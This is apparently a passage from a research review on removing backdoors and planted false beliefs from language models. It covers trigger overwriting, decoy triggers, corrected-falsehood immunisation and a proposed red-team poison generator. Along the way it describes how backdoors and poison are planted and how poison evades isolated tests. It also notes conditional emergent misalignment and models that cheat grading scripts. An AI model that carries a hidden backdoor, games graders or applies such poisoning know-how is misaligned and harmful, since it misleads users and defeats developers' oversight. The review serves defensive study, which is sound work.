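The models in *Sleeper Agents* date from 2023 or earlier. Many backdoors in newer open models also survive ordinary fine-tuning, but several teams have since removed backdoors by training on the trigger itself or a good substitute for it.

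### Overwriting or simulating the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor quite easily. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (4 billion) on ordinary instructions. To plant a backdoor, they put "Current year 2023" in the request and "You are stupid" in the answer in 5% of the examples. To remove it, they added the trigger to clean requests and trained the models to give the normal answer. These examples contain the trigger (t = 1), so training on them lowers w directly.

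If the trigger is unknown but the defender has seen the bad response, the defender can build a substitute in two steps:

1. min over p of −log P(r | p, x)
2. min over θ of −log P(y | p, x)

Here x is a clean request, y is its normal answer, r is the attacker's response and p is a short run of artificial tokens. A language model converts every real token into a list of numbers, and p consists of such lists that don't correspond to any words. The defender can therefore use gradients to adjust p gradually, like the pixels of an image. In the first step, the defender keeps the model fixed and adjusts p until it makes the model answer x with r. In the second, the defender keeps p fixed and trains the model to answer x with y even when p is present.

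The table shows the range of attack success rates across two models and two sets of instructions.

| Treatment | What the defender needs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.97–100% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | Clean examples | 94.9–99.9% |
| Preference training (DPO) | Preference data | 99.8–100% |
| Simulated trigger | The first token of the bad response | 0–0.13% |
| Simulated trigger | The whole bad response | 0–0.34% |
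| Overwriting | The trigger | 0–0.02% |
| Blending the model's weights with clean ones | A clean copy of the original model | 0% |

Using the simulated trigger did slightly more damage to the model than using the real one. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by up to 2.8 percentage points when the defender knew the whole response and up to 4.5 when the defender knew only its first token. Overwriting the real trigger lowered scores by less than one point.

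Li and colleagues argue that a bad response is easier to find than a trigger, because it has to serve the attacker's purpose and someone will notice it. That is reasonable when the backdoor produces insults, but they also assume that the bad response always comes at the start of the answer. A backdoor that inserts a different security hole into each program has no fixed opening words to simulate. The defender also has to see the backdoor produce a bad response first, which may be too late.

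Later methods also often start from the trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), the defender already knows the trigger. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the defender identifies the trigger, then trains a copy of the model to respond to prompts containing it as the original model responds to the same prompts without it.

*BEEAR* (2024) comes closest to the standard form of adversarial training. It relies on the observation that different triggers shift a model's internal activations in roughly the same direction. The defender repeatedly searches for a shift in these activations that makes the model begin a harmful answer with "Sure", then trains the model to stay safe under that shift. Activations, unlike sentences, can change gradually, so the defender can search something like the ε-neighbourhood used in standard adversarial training.

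The method worked less well when another team, Iwahana and colleagues, tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. It reduced the success rate of a random-string trigger from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. A trigger in the style of Shakespeare still worked in 59% of trials. The team mostly used default settings, so careful tuning might give better results. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that EmbedX, a later attack that optimises its trigger in the model's embedding space, also weakens the defence significantly.

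### Planting a second trigger and training it out

A developer has the advantage of acting after the poisoner, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) proposes a way to use it. Forethought is worried about a password that would make a powerful future model secretly loyal to one person. The developer would train in about 10 other passwords and then train them all out, in the hope that the unknown one disappears with them. The proposal is part of a rough research note that reports no experiments.

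Two teams published tests of the idea within six months. Iwahana and colleagues started with models whose hidden trigger made them comply with harmful requests. They planted a second backdoor by fine-tuning each model on 200 harmful requests that contained the made-up word "BadMagic" and had harmful answers, along with other harmful requests that the model should refuse. They then fine-tuned each model on 200 requests that contained "BadMagic" and were paired with refusals. The treatment took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor and never used the original trigger. The table shows the original trigger's success rate before and after treatment.

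| Original trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% → 1% | 85% → 1% | 78% → 0% |
| Style of Shakespeare | 93% → 7% | 88% → 3% | 87% → 1% |
| Sentence structure | 78% → 2% | 75% → 1% | 55% → 0% |

The test counted any answer without a refusal as a success for the attacker, so a model that simply refused more often would also score well. More frequent refusal probably isn't the main explanation, because when the team trained Llama on refusals without planting anything, the three triggers still worked in 58%, 88% and 24% of trials. Helpfulness scores stayed about the same for Llama and Qwen and fell by about half a point for Mistral.

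Part of the result with the random string may come from one of Llama's backdoors responding to words other than its own trigger. "BadMagic" set off that backdoor in a third of trials before anyone had planted the word. But "BadMagic" rarely set off Llama's other two backdoors before it was planted, and removing it still suppressed them.

The method also worked when the developer added the planted trigger during the same training run as the poison. In that setting, it reduced attack success rates from 72–91% to at most 3% in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and removed three hidden backdoors at once from smaller models.

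To find out why one removal affects another backdoor, the team measured how each trigger changes the model's activations:

Δ(t) = average over requests x of [ h(x with t) − h(x) ]

where h is the list of activations at one layer. They compared two triggers by the cosine of the angle between their changes, which is 1 when the changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, and a string compared with a style or a sentence structure scored 0.6 to 0.8. Very different triggers apparently feed into the same switch from refusing to complying, so training that disables the switch for one disables it for the others.

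Training out a planted backdoor may not remove a hidden one with a different purpose, because the two may not share a mechanism. The team took models with a hidden trigger that unlocked harmful answers, planted a second trigger that made them say "You are stupid", and then trained the second one out. The planted backdoor disappeared, but the hidden one mostly remained. Its success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and barely changed in Mistral, from 83% to 84%. The defender therefore has to guess what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do, but doesn't have to guess the trigger.

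Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor can sometimes spread to backdoors with other behaviours. They studied eight backdoors in six open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Four triggers switched the text to French, German, capitals or lower case, two made it positive or negative, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They removed one backdoor at a time by training the models on ordinary web text that contained its trigger but continued normally.

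In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. Training on clean text without any trigger removed none of the backdoors. The two fixed-sentence backdoors survived almost every attempt to remove them indirectly. In the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted the French and German triggers during pretraining, removing either one also removed the other, so the effect isn't limited to backdoors planted by brief fine-tuning.

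Removing one backdoor suppressed another only when it changed the network in nearly the same way as removing the other directly. The other backdoor's success rate stayed high until the changes were similar enough, then dropped sharply. Developers can't measure this similarity for an unknown trigger, because the calculation requires prompts that contain it. All eight triggers were sequences of three rare words, so the models may have partly learned to ignore odd words in general. When the researchers replaced one backdoor's trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on that backdoor, but the two had never affected each other much.

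Forethought's proposal would probably require planting ten triggers with different purposes, which neither team did. Iwahana and colleagues suggest covering many purposes at once but warn that this could require more resources and make the model less useful. They didn't test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and could try to build a backdoor that changes the activations in an unusual way. The fixed-sentence backdoors suggest that some behaviours already resist indirect removal.

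Forethought also proposes that the developer train the model so that a master password overrides all the others, and then include that password in every prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*P2P*, 2025) had already tested something similar on models of about 8 billion parameters that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added a harmless trigger to a share of the training reviews and gave those reviews new labels with the same meanings. In use, every review carries the harmless trigger, and only the new labels count as answers. Attack success rates fell from nearly 100% to between 0.3% and 14%.

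This approach suppresses a backdoor without removing it. The poison stays in the training data, and anyone who runs the model without the harmless trigger may lose the protection. The film-review results also provide little evidence about open-ended writing, where the defender can't replace a short list of labels.

### Clean behaviour in ordinary tests

A model can acquire something like a trigger even if nobody chose one. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to undo this effect in GPT-4o by training it further on 10,000 examples of a helpful, harmless assistant.

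The model then looked clean on the usual test of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. But when the researchers told it to write its answers inside a Python template, which resembled the insecure-code data, harmful answers were about ten times as common. The rate was still only 0.41%, or roughly 10 answers in 2,400, all from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers. The clean training had therefore removed nearly all of the bad behaviour, and what remained appeared mostly with the template, which the usual test doesn't include.

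Mixing the good and bad examples was much less effective than training on the good ones afterwards. With 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary prompts but to 22% of prompts with the Python template. At 90% insecure code, it still appeared safe on ordinary prompts, and the rate with the template was 25%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

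The formula σ(b + wt) describes these results well, with insecure code or fish as the trigger. The good examples contain no fish, so the model learns from them how to behave when fish are absent.

Developers sometimes create such a condition deliberately, through inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or explains it, so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction and doesn't adopt it generally. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on data containing 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without the added instruction, models trained on this data called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when a prompt asked for that format.

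The researchers trained models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", a technique called inoculation. When the instruction was left out after training, most models rarely or never adopted such a character. When it was included, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often triggered the persona. Inoculation had made the behaviour rarer in ordinary use but stronger under certain prompts, which a tester would have had trouble guessing.

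### Clean data that creates a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can turn nearly harmless poison into a working backdoor. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German, but a model can pick up traits from another copy's output even when they aren't visible there. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

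More training doesn't explain this, because the same 5,000 lists had no effect when the model trained on them alone for as many steps. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. The table shows the German result and two others from the same model.

| Poison | Behaviour with the trigger | Poison alone | Poison and clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
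| Number lists from a model told to speak German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names that went out of use after the 19th century | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat a grading script, with an inoculation prompt | Gives harmful answers on other subjects | 6.7% | 15.7% |

The third result is smaller but more worrying. Each training set in that experiment had 970 examples, so the mixture that produced the 15.7% rate contained only about 194 poisoned ones. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%, and the trained model's rate stayed close to that under an ordinary assistant prompt. A developer who tested the poisoned examples in isolation would have seen very little wrong with them.

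The researchers explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poison, the task (continuing a list) always appears together with the trigger (the name Michael), so training can attribute the German to either. It attributes it to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve lists. The clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The share of the trait that appears in conversation with the trigger is

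L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists blaming the task and the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

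The experiments mostly agree with the formula. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. In the cheating experiment, however, general instructions still raised the rate of harmful answers to 9.7%, so unrelated data isn't always safe. The formula also doesn't explain why enough poison sometimes works alone, as it did in Gemma-3-4b with 50,000 or more lists.

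A small image classifier behaved similarly. The team added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". After training on these and on unpatched, correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the classifier classified 9.8% of those digits as 7s when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. In both cases the patch worked almost every time on digits from 0 to 4, so here the clean data made an existing backdoor spread to new digits.

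These results seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that extra clean data made little difference and that later clean training slowly weakened a backdoor. But the poison in that study taught the trigger effectively on its own, while the poison in most of these experiments needed clean data to resolve its ambiguity. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on small models, so it isn't clear whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

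When the team deleted the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. This suggests that, as a precaution, a developer who combines data from several suppliers could first remove templates, tags and other marks that identify the source. This wouldn't help if the trigger were part of the content, as fish was in the recipes.

### When removal is real

Researchers who plant a backdoor can check whether they have removed it by testing the real trigger. A developer facing an unknown attacker can't do this, and will see the same clean test results whether the backdoor is gone or only hidden. The developer has to judge by what the adversarial training data contained. There is good evidence that training weakens the backdoor itself when the data pairs correct answers with the trigger, or with a substitute that the network handles in nearly the same way.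 If the data included only prompts without the trigger, good results on similar prompts are almost no evidence about whether the backdoor remains.

Planting and removing a trigger is therefore most promising against backdoors whose purpose a developer can easily guess, such as unlocking harmful answers, and much less promising against those that favour one company or insert a rare flaw into code. The largest model in these tests had 32 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on the biggest current models.

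Even the best results do not rule out successful attacks. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 test requests, so a measured attack success rate of 0% is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who knew the trigger and tried 100 different requests would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

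## Training language models on falsehoods marked as false

A planted belief has no trigger for a defender to pair with correct answers. The closest equivalent is to pair the false claim itself with a correction, which is called immunisation, by analogy with vaccines. The evidence comes from language models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### The proposal

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) argue that a model learns how misinformation sounds as well as what it claims. They list recurring patterns, such as invented studies, vague appeals to "some experts", and questions that assume something false ("When did the government admit the cover-up?"). Deleting particular false claims from the training data leaves these patterns in place and doesn't teach the model to reject false claims that users bring up. They therefore propose adding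 false claims, each with a correction, to the fine-tuning data.

In adversarial training terms, the false claim is the attack and the correction is the correct label. But the claims come from a fixed list, with no search for those the current model is most likely to accept.

The proposal has four design rules:

- **Dosage.** False claims with corrections should make up about 5% to 10% of the fine-tuning data. Too few have no effect, and too many could teach the model to produce misinformation.
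- **Labelling.** Every false claim carries an explicit statement that it is false, along with the correct information. Without clear labels, the researchers warn, immunisation becomes poisoning.
- **Quarantine.** Developers store the false claims apart from other data and record where each came from, who checked it and how they used it.
- **Diversity.** The claims should cover many subjects, languages and styles of persuasion, so that the model learns general patterns instead of memorising a list.

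The developer spreads the pairs throughout fine-tuning and adds "boosters" when new false stories appear.

### Results in four small models

To test the idea, Raza and colleagues collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checking sources. They mixed the claims and their corrections with 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs, so the false claims made up 5% of the examples. They then fine-tuned four open models on this mixture and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They also measured how often each model rejected 200 false claims that were not in its training data.

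| Model | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | False claims rejected before | False claims rejected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 38.2% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 68.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35.1% | 48.3% | 43.0% | 74.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 55.8% | 47.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 58.2% | 51.0% | 82.5% |

On average, TruthfulQA scores rose by 12.4 percentage points and rejection of false claims rose by 30.2, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.5. Three of the four models gained exactly 31.5 points on the rejection test, or 63 more claims out of 200, which is a strange coincidence and a good reason for another team to repeat the experiment.

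Protection carried over only partly to new subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. The science and politics rates are probably still an improvement, since the original models rejected 41.5% to 51% of the mixed set, but the paper gives no starting figure for each subject.

The team also varied the dose in Mistral-7B.

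| Share of examples that are false claims with corrections | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 5%. Raising the dose from 10% to 20% added 1.5 points to the rejection rate but lowered the MMLU score by 1.9 points, to 3.2 points below the original model's. The rise in the rejection rate with dose also suggests that the corrections caused the gains, since fine-tuning on the truthful questions alone would not produce this pattern.

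The main weakness is that the rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that called everything false would score 100%. The immunisation data also contained only false claims, which could encourage a model to do this. Raza and colleagues recognise the risk, giving the example of a model that refuses to discuss vaccines, but they report no rejection rate for true claims.

### A test with genuine requests

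In a related experiment in *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) included true information. They studied models that use simulated tools to act on messages, for example by making a payment or changing a calendar. They fine-tuned two models to respond to 249 invented false notices with a refusal and to 249 genuine notices with the correct action. They trained a control model only on genuine notices. They tested the models on 204 real scams and false claims and 203 genuine requests. In one version of the test, the model first had to rate how credible the message was.

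| Model and test | Harmful actions, original | Harmful actions, control | Harmful actions, trained on both | Genuine requests completed, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.0% |

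Training on both kinds of notice protected the models against real attacks that were not in their training data, without making them refuse everything. But when Gemma rated messages first, it refused or mishandled about one genuine request in six, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for its control. The protection was also much weaker when the models did not rate messages first, and an ordinary user would not ask them to. For Llama without ratings, results varied so much across the three training runs that the researchers could not rule out that the training had no effect.

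The control models did worse than the original models because training only on genuine notices taught them to act on nearly everything. One-sided data can evidently shift a model's general tendency to accept or reject claims, so a test of immunisation needs to include true claims too.

Recognising a falsehood also didn't reliably stop a model from acting on it. Five models without any such training carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful requests that came with notices they had just rated untrustworthy. A high rejection rate in conversation may therefore be weak evidence of what a model does when it has tools.

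### Labels on false documents

Immunisation assumes that a model can train on a false claim without absorbing it if the claim is clearly marked as false. Slocum and colleagues found that this assumption often fails. They added disclaimers to the top of the machine-written documents they had used to plant false beliefs. One was a single sentence stating that someone had put the document into the training data to make models believe something false. Another also summarised the false story and listed its untrue parts. A third called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

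The disclaimers reduced belief only in egregious claims, such as the inverse-cube law of gravity. Training instilled more plausible claims almost as strongly as it did without the disclaimers. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false, but they had still learned the plausible claims from them.

The result was the same in conversations where an assistant stated the false claim as fact. A warning at the start of the user's question worked slightly better than one at the start of the answer, but neither affected belief in the plausible claims.

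One change that did work was to put the false story in the model's instructions, say that it was false, and tell the model to pretend otherwise during the conversation. The researchers trained the model on false answers under these instructions. When they removed the instructions for testing, the model did not believe any class of claim. With documents instead of answers, the same approach prevented belief only in the egregious claims and weakened it in the rest.

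Other evidence that models ignore denials is more limited. A LessWrong user, gabeorosan, ran a small fine-tuning test after reading a paper on "negation neglect" and found that a plain denial had little effect. Attributing the text to a fiction writer, or quoting an expert who called it false, seemed to work better. A commenter pointed out that a test with one claim could not show whether the model had learned to heed such warnings or only to disbelieve that claim. gabeorosan agreed, and said the difference was largely due to phrasing.

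On the open web, a falsehood and the label marking it as false are often in different documents. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on 161 well-known scientific papers that journals had withdrawn. The models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. The retraction notices may have been missing from the models' training data, or included without affecting their answers. The models also rarely classified any paper as retracted, and made only 55 false claims of retraction about 34,070 sound articles.

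A developer who finds a false document could correct its text instead of labelling it. Tian and Rizoiu tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), using Facebook posts that falsely claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson over Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

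The correction has to change the description of events as well as the number. In a separate test, passages that gave the correct count of 24 but still used the phrase "arrests for arson" led models to report such arrests in 58% of answers, while passages that gave the false count of 183 but described criminal charges never led models to report them.

### One claim in two formats

The good results with corrections and the poor ones with disclaimers may come from what each format trains the model to write. In fine-tuning, the loss is

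L = −Σ m_t log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

where m_t is 1 if the token counts in training and 0 if the model only reads it. Developers usually set m_t to 0 for the user's question and 1 for the answer. In document training, nearly every token counts. The table shows the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F in both formats.

| Format | Text the model only reads | Text the model learns to write |
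|---|---|---|
| False claim with a correction | "Do professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F?" | "No, that is false. Most cakes bake at 350 °F." |
| Document with a disclaimer | A short tag, if there is one | "The document below is false. Professional bakers set their ovens to 450 °F, which gives the cake a dark crust…" and several hundred more tokens |

In the first format, training raises the probability of "false" and "350". The number 450 appears only in the question, so the model is never trained to write it. In the second, training repeatedly raises the probability of "450" after "set their ovens to". The disclaimer is only one sentence, and all the others train the model to continue the false story.

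Slocum and colleagues' conversations support this explanation. They were laid out like a correction pair, but the answer stated the falsehood, and a warning barely helped. What the model learned to write therefore seems to matter more than whether the text is a document or a conversation. In other conversations without warnings, planting a belief also worked less well when the model wasn't trained to predict the user's words.

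The formula σ(b + wt), used earlier for hidden triggers, shows how training on a false claim with a disclaimer can make a model repeat the claim without it. Here the formula gives the probability that the model states the false version, with t = 1 when the disclaimer is present and t = 0 when it is absent. Every training document includes the disclaimer, so t is always 1, the gradients for b and w are equal, and both rise by the same amount. Without the disclaimer the probability is σ(b), so it rises too. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that training continues until the false version has a probability of 95% with the disclaimer present.

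| Claim and label | Starting b | Starting w | False answer without the label, before | False answer without the label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible claim, disclaimer | −1 | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| Egregious claim, disclaimer | −8 | 0 | 0.03% | 7% |
| Plausible claim, instruction to pretend | −1 | 3.5 | 27% | 31% |

Without any label, all three would end at 95%. The disclaimer protects well against the egregious claim because b starts so low that half of the total change isn't enough to make the false answer likely. The instruction to pretend works because a model that can already play along gives the false answer 92% of the time before any training, so it has little left to learn and b hardly moves.

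Slocum and colleagues similarly suggest that training updates a part of the model used for role-play. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports the same effect for bad behaviour. When a model was fine-tuned with an instruction calling it "a malicious, evil assistant", it showed almost no emergent misalignment once the instruction was removed. But Dubiński and colleagues showed that such behaviour can return under prompts that resemble the training instruction. A false claim learned while pretending might return in the same way.

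The formula is too simple to explain all the results. It predicts more benefit from disclaimers on plausible claims than the experiments found, and it doesn't explain why the longest disclaimer failed. That disclaimer summarised the false story in advance, which should have made the rest of the document easy to predict and left the model less to learn from it.

The amount of training also differed. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for a single claim, while Raza and colleagues used an average of one pair for each of 1,611 claims. With so little training per claim, the models would probably not have learned most of the claims even without labels. The immunisation results therefore don't show that a label makes a large amount of false text safe. Testing that would require training models on the same claims in both formats, with equal numbers of tokens.

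### Resistance to later poisoning

Raza and colleagues tested whether a model rejects a false claim from a user. A defence against data poisoning has the harder task of stopping the model from learning the claim when thousands of later documents repeat it as fact. Neither they nor Kanaan and colleagues poisoned a model after its protective training, and no published study seems to have done so after training on pairs of false claims and corrections.

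In one of two experiments that come close to immunisation, Slocum and colleagues first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document finetuning, then on the false documents. The earlier training did not reduce the model's belief in the planted claims. But the article described the method in general and corrected no false claims, so the training resembled general teaching about misinformation more than immunisation.

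Krasheninnikov and colleagues obtained a more hopeful result with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained the model on definitions of them, such as "xyz" meaning Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers in the rest of the data, and those with the second always contradicted them. The model then trained on new definitions, some with each tag, without any questions. It absorbed less from those with the tag that had previously marked false definitions.

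Training on falsehoods thus made the model more resistant to later training. The effect was small, but it was consistent across 20 runs and grew with model size. It also depended on the model recognising the source. In one test, the model learned more from a tag it had never encountered than from the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. If web text works the same way, an attacker could avoid this resistance by publishing on a new website.

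Poison may also come first, during pretraining, and immunisation would then have to correct falsehoods the model had already learned from the web. Tian and Rizoiu tested such a repair. They poisoned models with false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then trained them on the true statements until the models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons.

The models still could not use the restored facts. In one game, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities, and a fixed program used the answers to choose one of eight cards. With the corrected models' answers, the program chose the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. It chose the right card 88.4% of the time with answers from models that had received the same correction but had never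 trained on the false statements.

Few of the wrong choices were the planted capital, so the models had not simply kept the false belief. Their yes-or-no answers had become close to random. This result comes from one model trained three times, with false statements replacing all the true ones. When the training data contained both, as web data would, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

A proper test of immunisation against later poisoning would use three copies of one model. One copy would train on false claims with corrections, another on the same corrections without the false claims, and a third on unrelated true text of the same length. All three would then train on ordinary text mixed with unlabelled false documents, in amounts ranging from a few hundred to 40,000. Raising the share of false statements in steps and checking the model throughout training, as Churina and colleagues did,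 would show when the poisoning took effect in each copy.

The false documents should cover claims from the immunisation data, new claims on the same subjects, and claims on subjects absent from the data. The researchers would have to test whether the model uses each claim indirectly, as well as how it answers direct questions about it.

Tests of immunisation would need to distinguish a lower starting probability from slower learning. Suppose an ordinary model gives a false answer a probability of 20%, and a certain number of poisoned documents raises it to 80%. If immunisation only lowers the starting probability to 5%, and the documents shift the log-odds by the same amount, the immunised model ends at 46%. This lower result could be mistaken for resistance to the documents, but twice as many would raise the probability to 93%. If immunisation also halved the effect of each document, the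 original number would raise it to 17%, and twice as many to 46%.

The test should also include documents about true but surprising events. An immunised model might resist the poison only because it had become slower to learn anything unexpected, and a developer could not use such a model to keep up with the news.

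## Running a red-team generator alongside language-model training

A red-team generator would search throughout training for poison that works on the current model, whereas Raza and colleagues took false claims from a fixed list. The model would train on corrected versions of the poison the generator found. Geiping and colleagues did something similar for image classifiers by making fresh poison in every batch. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have run the whole loop on a language model, although researchers have tested most of its parts separately.

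### One round of the loop

Suppose a developer wants to protect a model against false claims such as the one that cakes should bake at 450 °F. One round would work like this:

1. A program picks a false claim for which the developer has a checked correction.
2. The generator, a second language model, writes eight different sets of documents that treat the claim as true.
3. The program makes eight temporary copies of the main model and trains each one on a different set, mixed with ordinary text.
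4. The program gives every copy the same test questions. Some ask for the temperature directly, and others involve it only indirectly, such as a request for smart-oven code.
5. The generator receives a reward for each set according to how far that copy's answers moved towards the false claim. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to write documents like those in the most effective sets.
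6. The program deletes the copies, and the main model trains on the most effective material with the truth attached. Ordinary training then continues until the next round.

For a direct question, the developer could measure the movement as

shift = s(copy) − s(main model)

where s = log p(false answer) − log p(true answer). Suppose the main model gives 450 °F a probability of 5% and 350 °F the other 95%. One copy trains on invented recipe blogs and gives 450 °F a probability of 20%, which is a shift of about 1.6. Another trains on paraphrases of a single article and reaches 8%, a shift of 0.5. The generator would learn to write more like the recipe blogs.

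In the last step, the model should learn to write a correction that states the truth, since disclaimers on false documents often fail. The loop could also defend against backdoors. The generator would write examples that link a trigger to bad behaviour, and the main model would train on the same trigger paired with normal answers.

### The parts that researchers have tested

Slocum and colleagues carried out steps 2 to 4 when they used machine-written documents to plant false claims in models and tested how deeply the models believed them. AI agents can also run this kind of cycle with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, measured the result and tried again. The agents were trying to fix failures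 such as deception and sycophancy, but a poison generator would need the same kind of feedback.

Rewarding a generator for its text's effect on another model also works, at least on a small scale. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) had a Llama 3.2 model paraphrase English Wikipedia articles. They trained a second model on the paraphrases and rewarded the generator based on how the training changed that model. When the reward depended on how well the second model predicted German text, the generator began writing in German, although its instructions never mentioned translation. In another test, training on the paraphrases changed a 21-by-21 block of GPT-2's weights so that the pattern of increases and decreases formed a scannable QR code. None of the tests planted a false belief, and the second model had no defence.

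The closest working relative of the defender's half is PATCHER, a method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It protects openly released models from people who fine-tune them to give harmful answers. PATCHER first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records how much each parameter changed. It then trains the main model on safe answers for 1,000 steps, with the loss

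½ L(θ + δ) + ½ L(θ)

where θ is the main model's parameters and δ is the recorded change. The first term is the loss on safe answers after adding the attack's changes to the model. Reducing it leads to parameters that still produce safe answers after such an attack. The cycle repeats 15 times.

In the main test, an attacker fine-tuned a defended 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics exercises. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HEx-PHI.

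| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | AdvBench, ordinary safety training | AdvBench, PATCHER | HEx-PHI, ordinary safety training | HEx-PHI, PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, also used for the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 18.2% | 58.6% | 26.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% | 71.1% | 57.3% |

PATCHER worked well when the real attack used the same kind of data as the simulated ones, but it hardly helped on AdvBench when the real attack used data from Toxic-DPO. Its simulated attacks all used one fixed dataset. A generator that kept producing new kinds of poison might do better, though nobody has tested that.

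PATCHER gives the model a safer starting point and also seems to slow harmful learning. In the later cycles, the loss on safe answers rose more slowly during the simulated attack than in a model with ordinary safety training. Resistance to poison requires this slowing, which the experiments with corrected falsehoods did not test for. A developer could therefore try PATCHER's loss in step 6 by taking δ from a copy trained on false documents and training the main model to state the truth with δ added.

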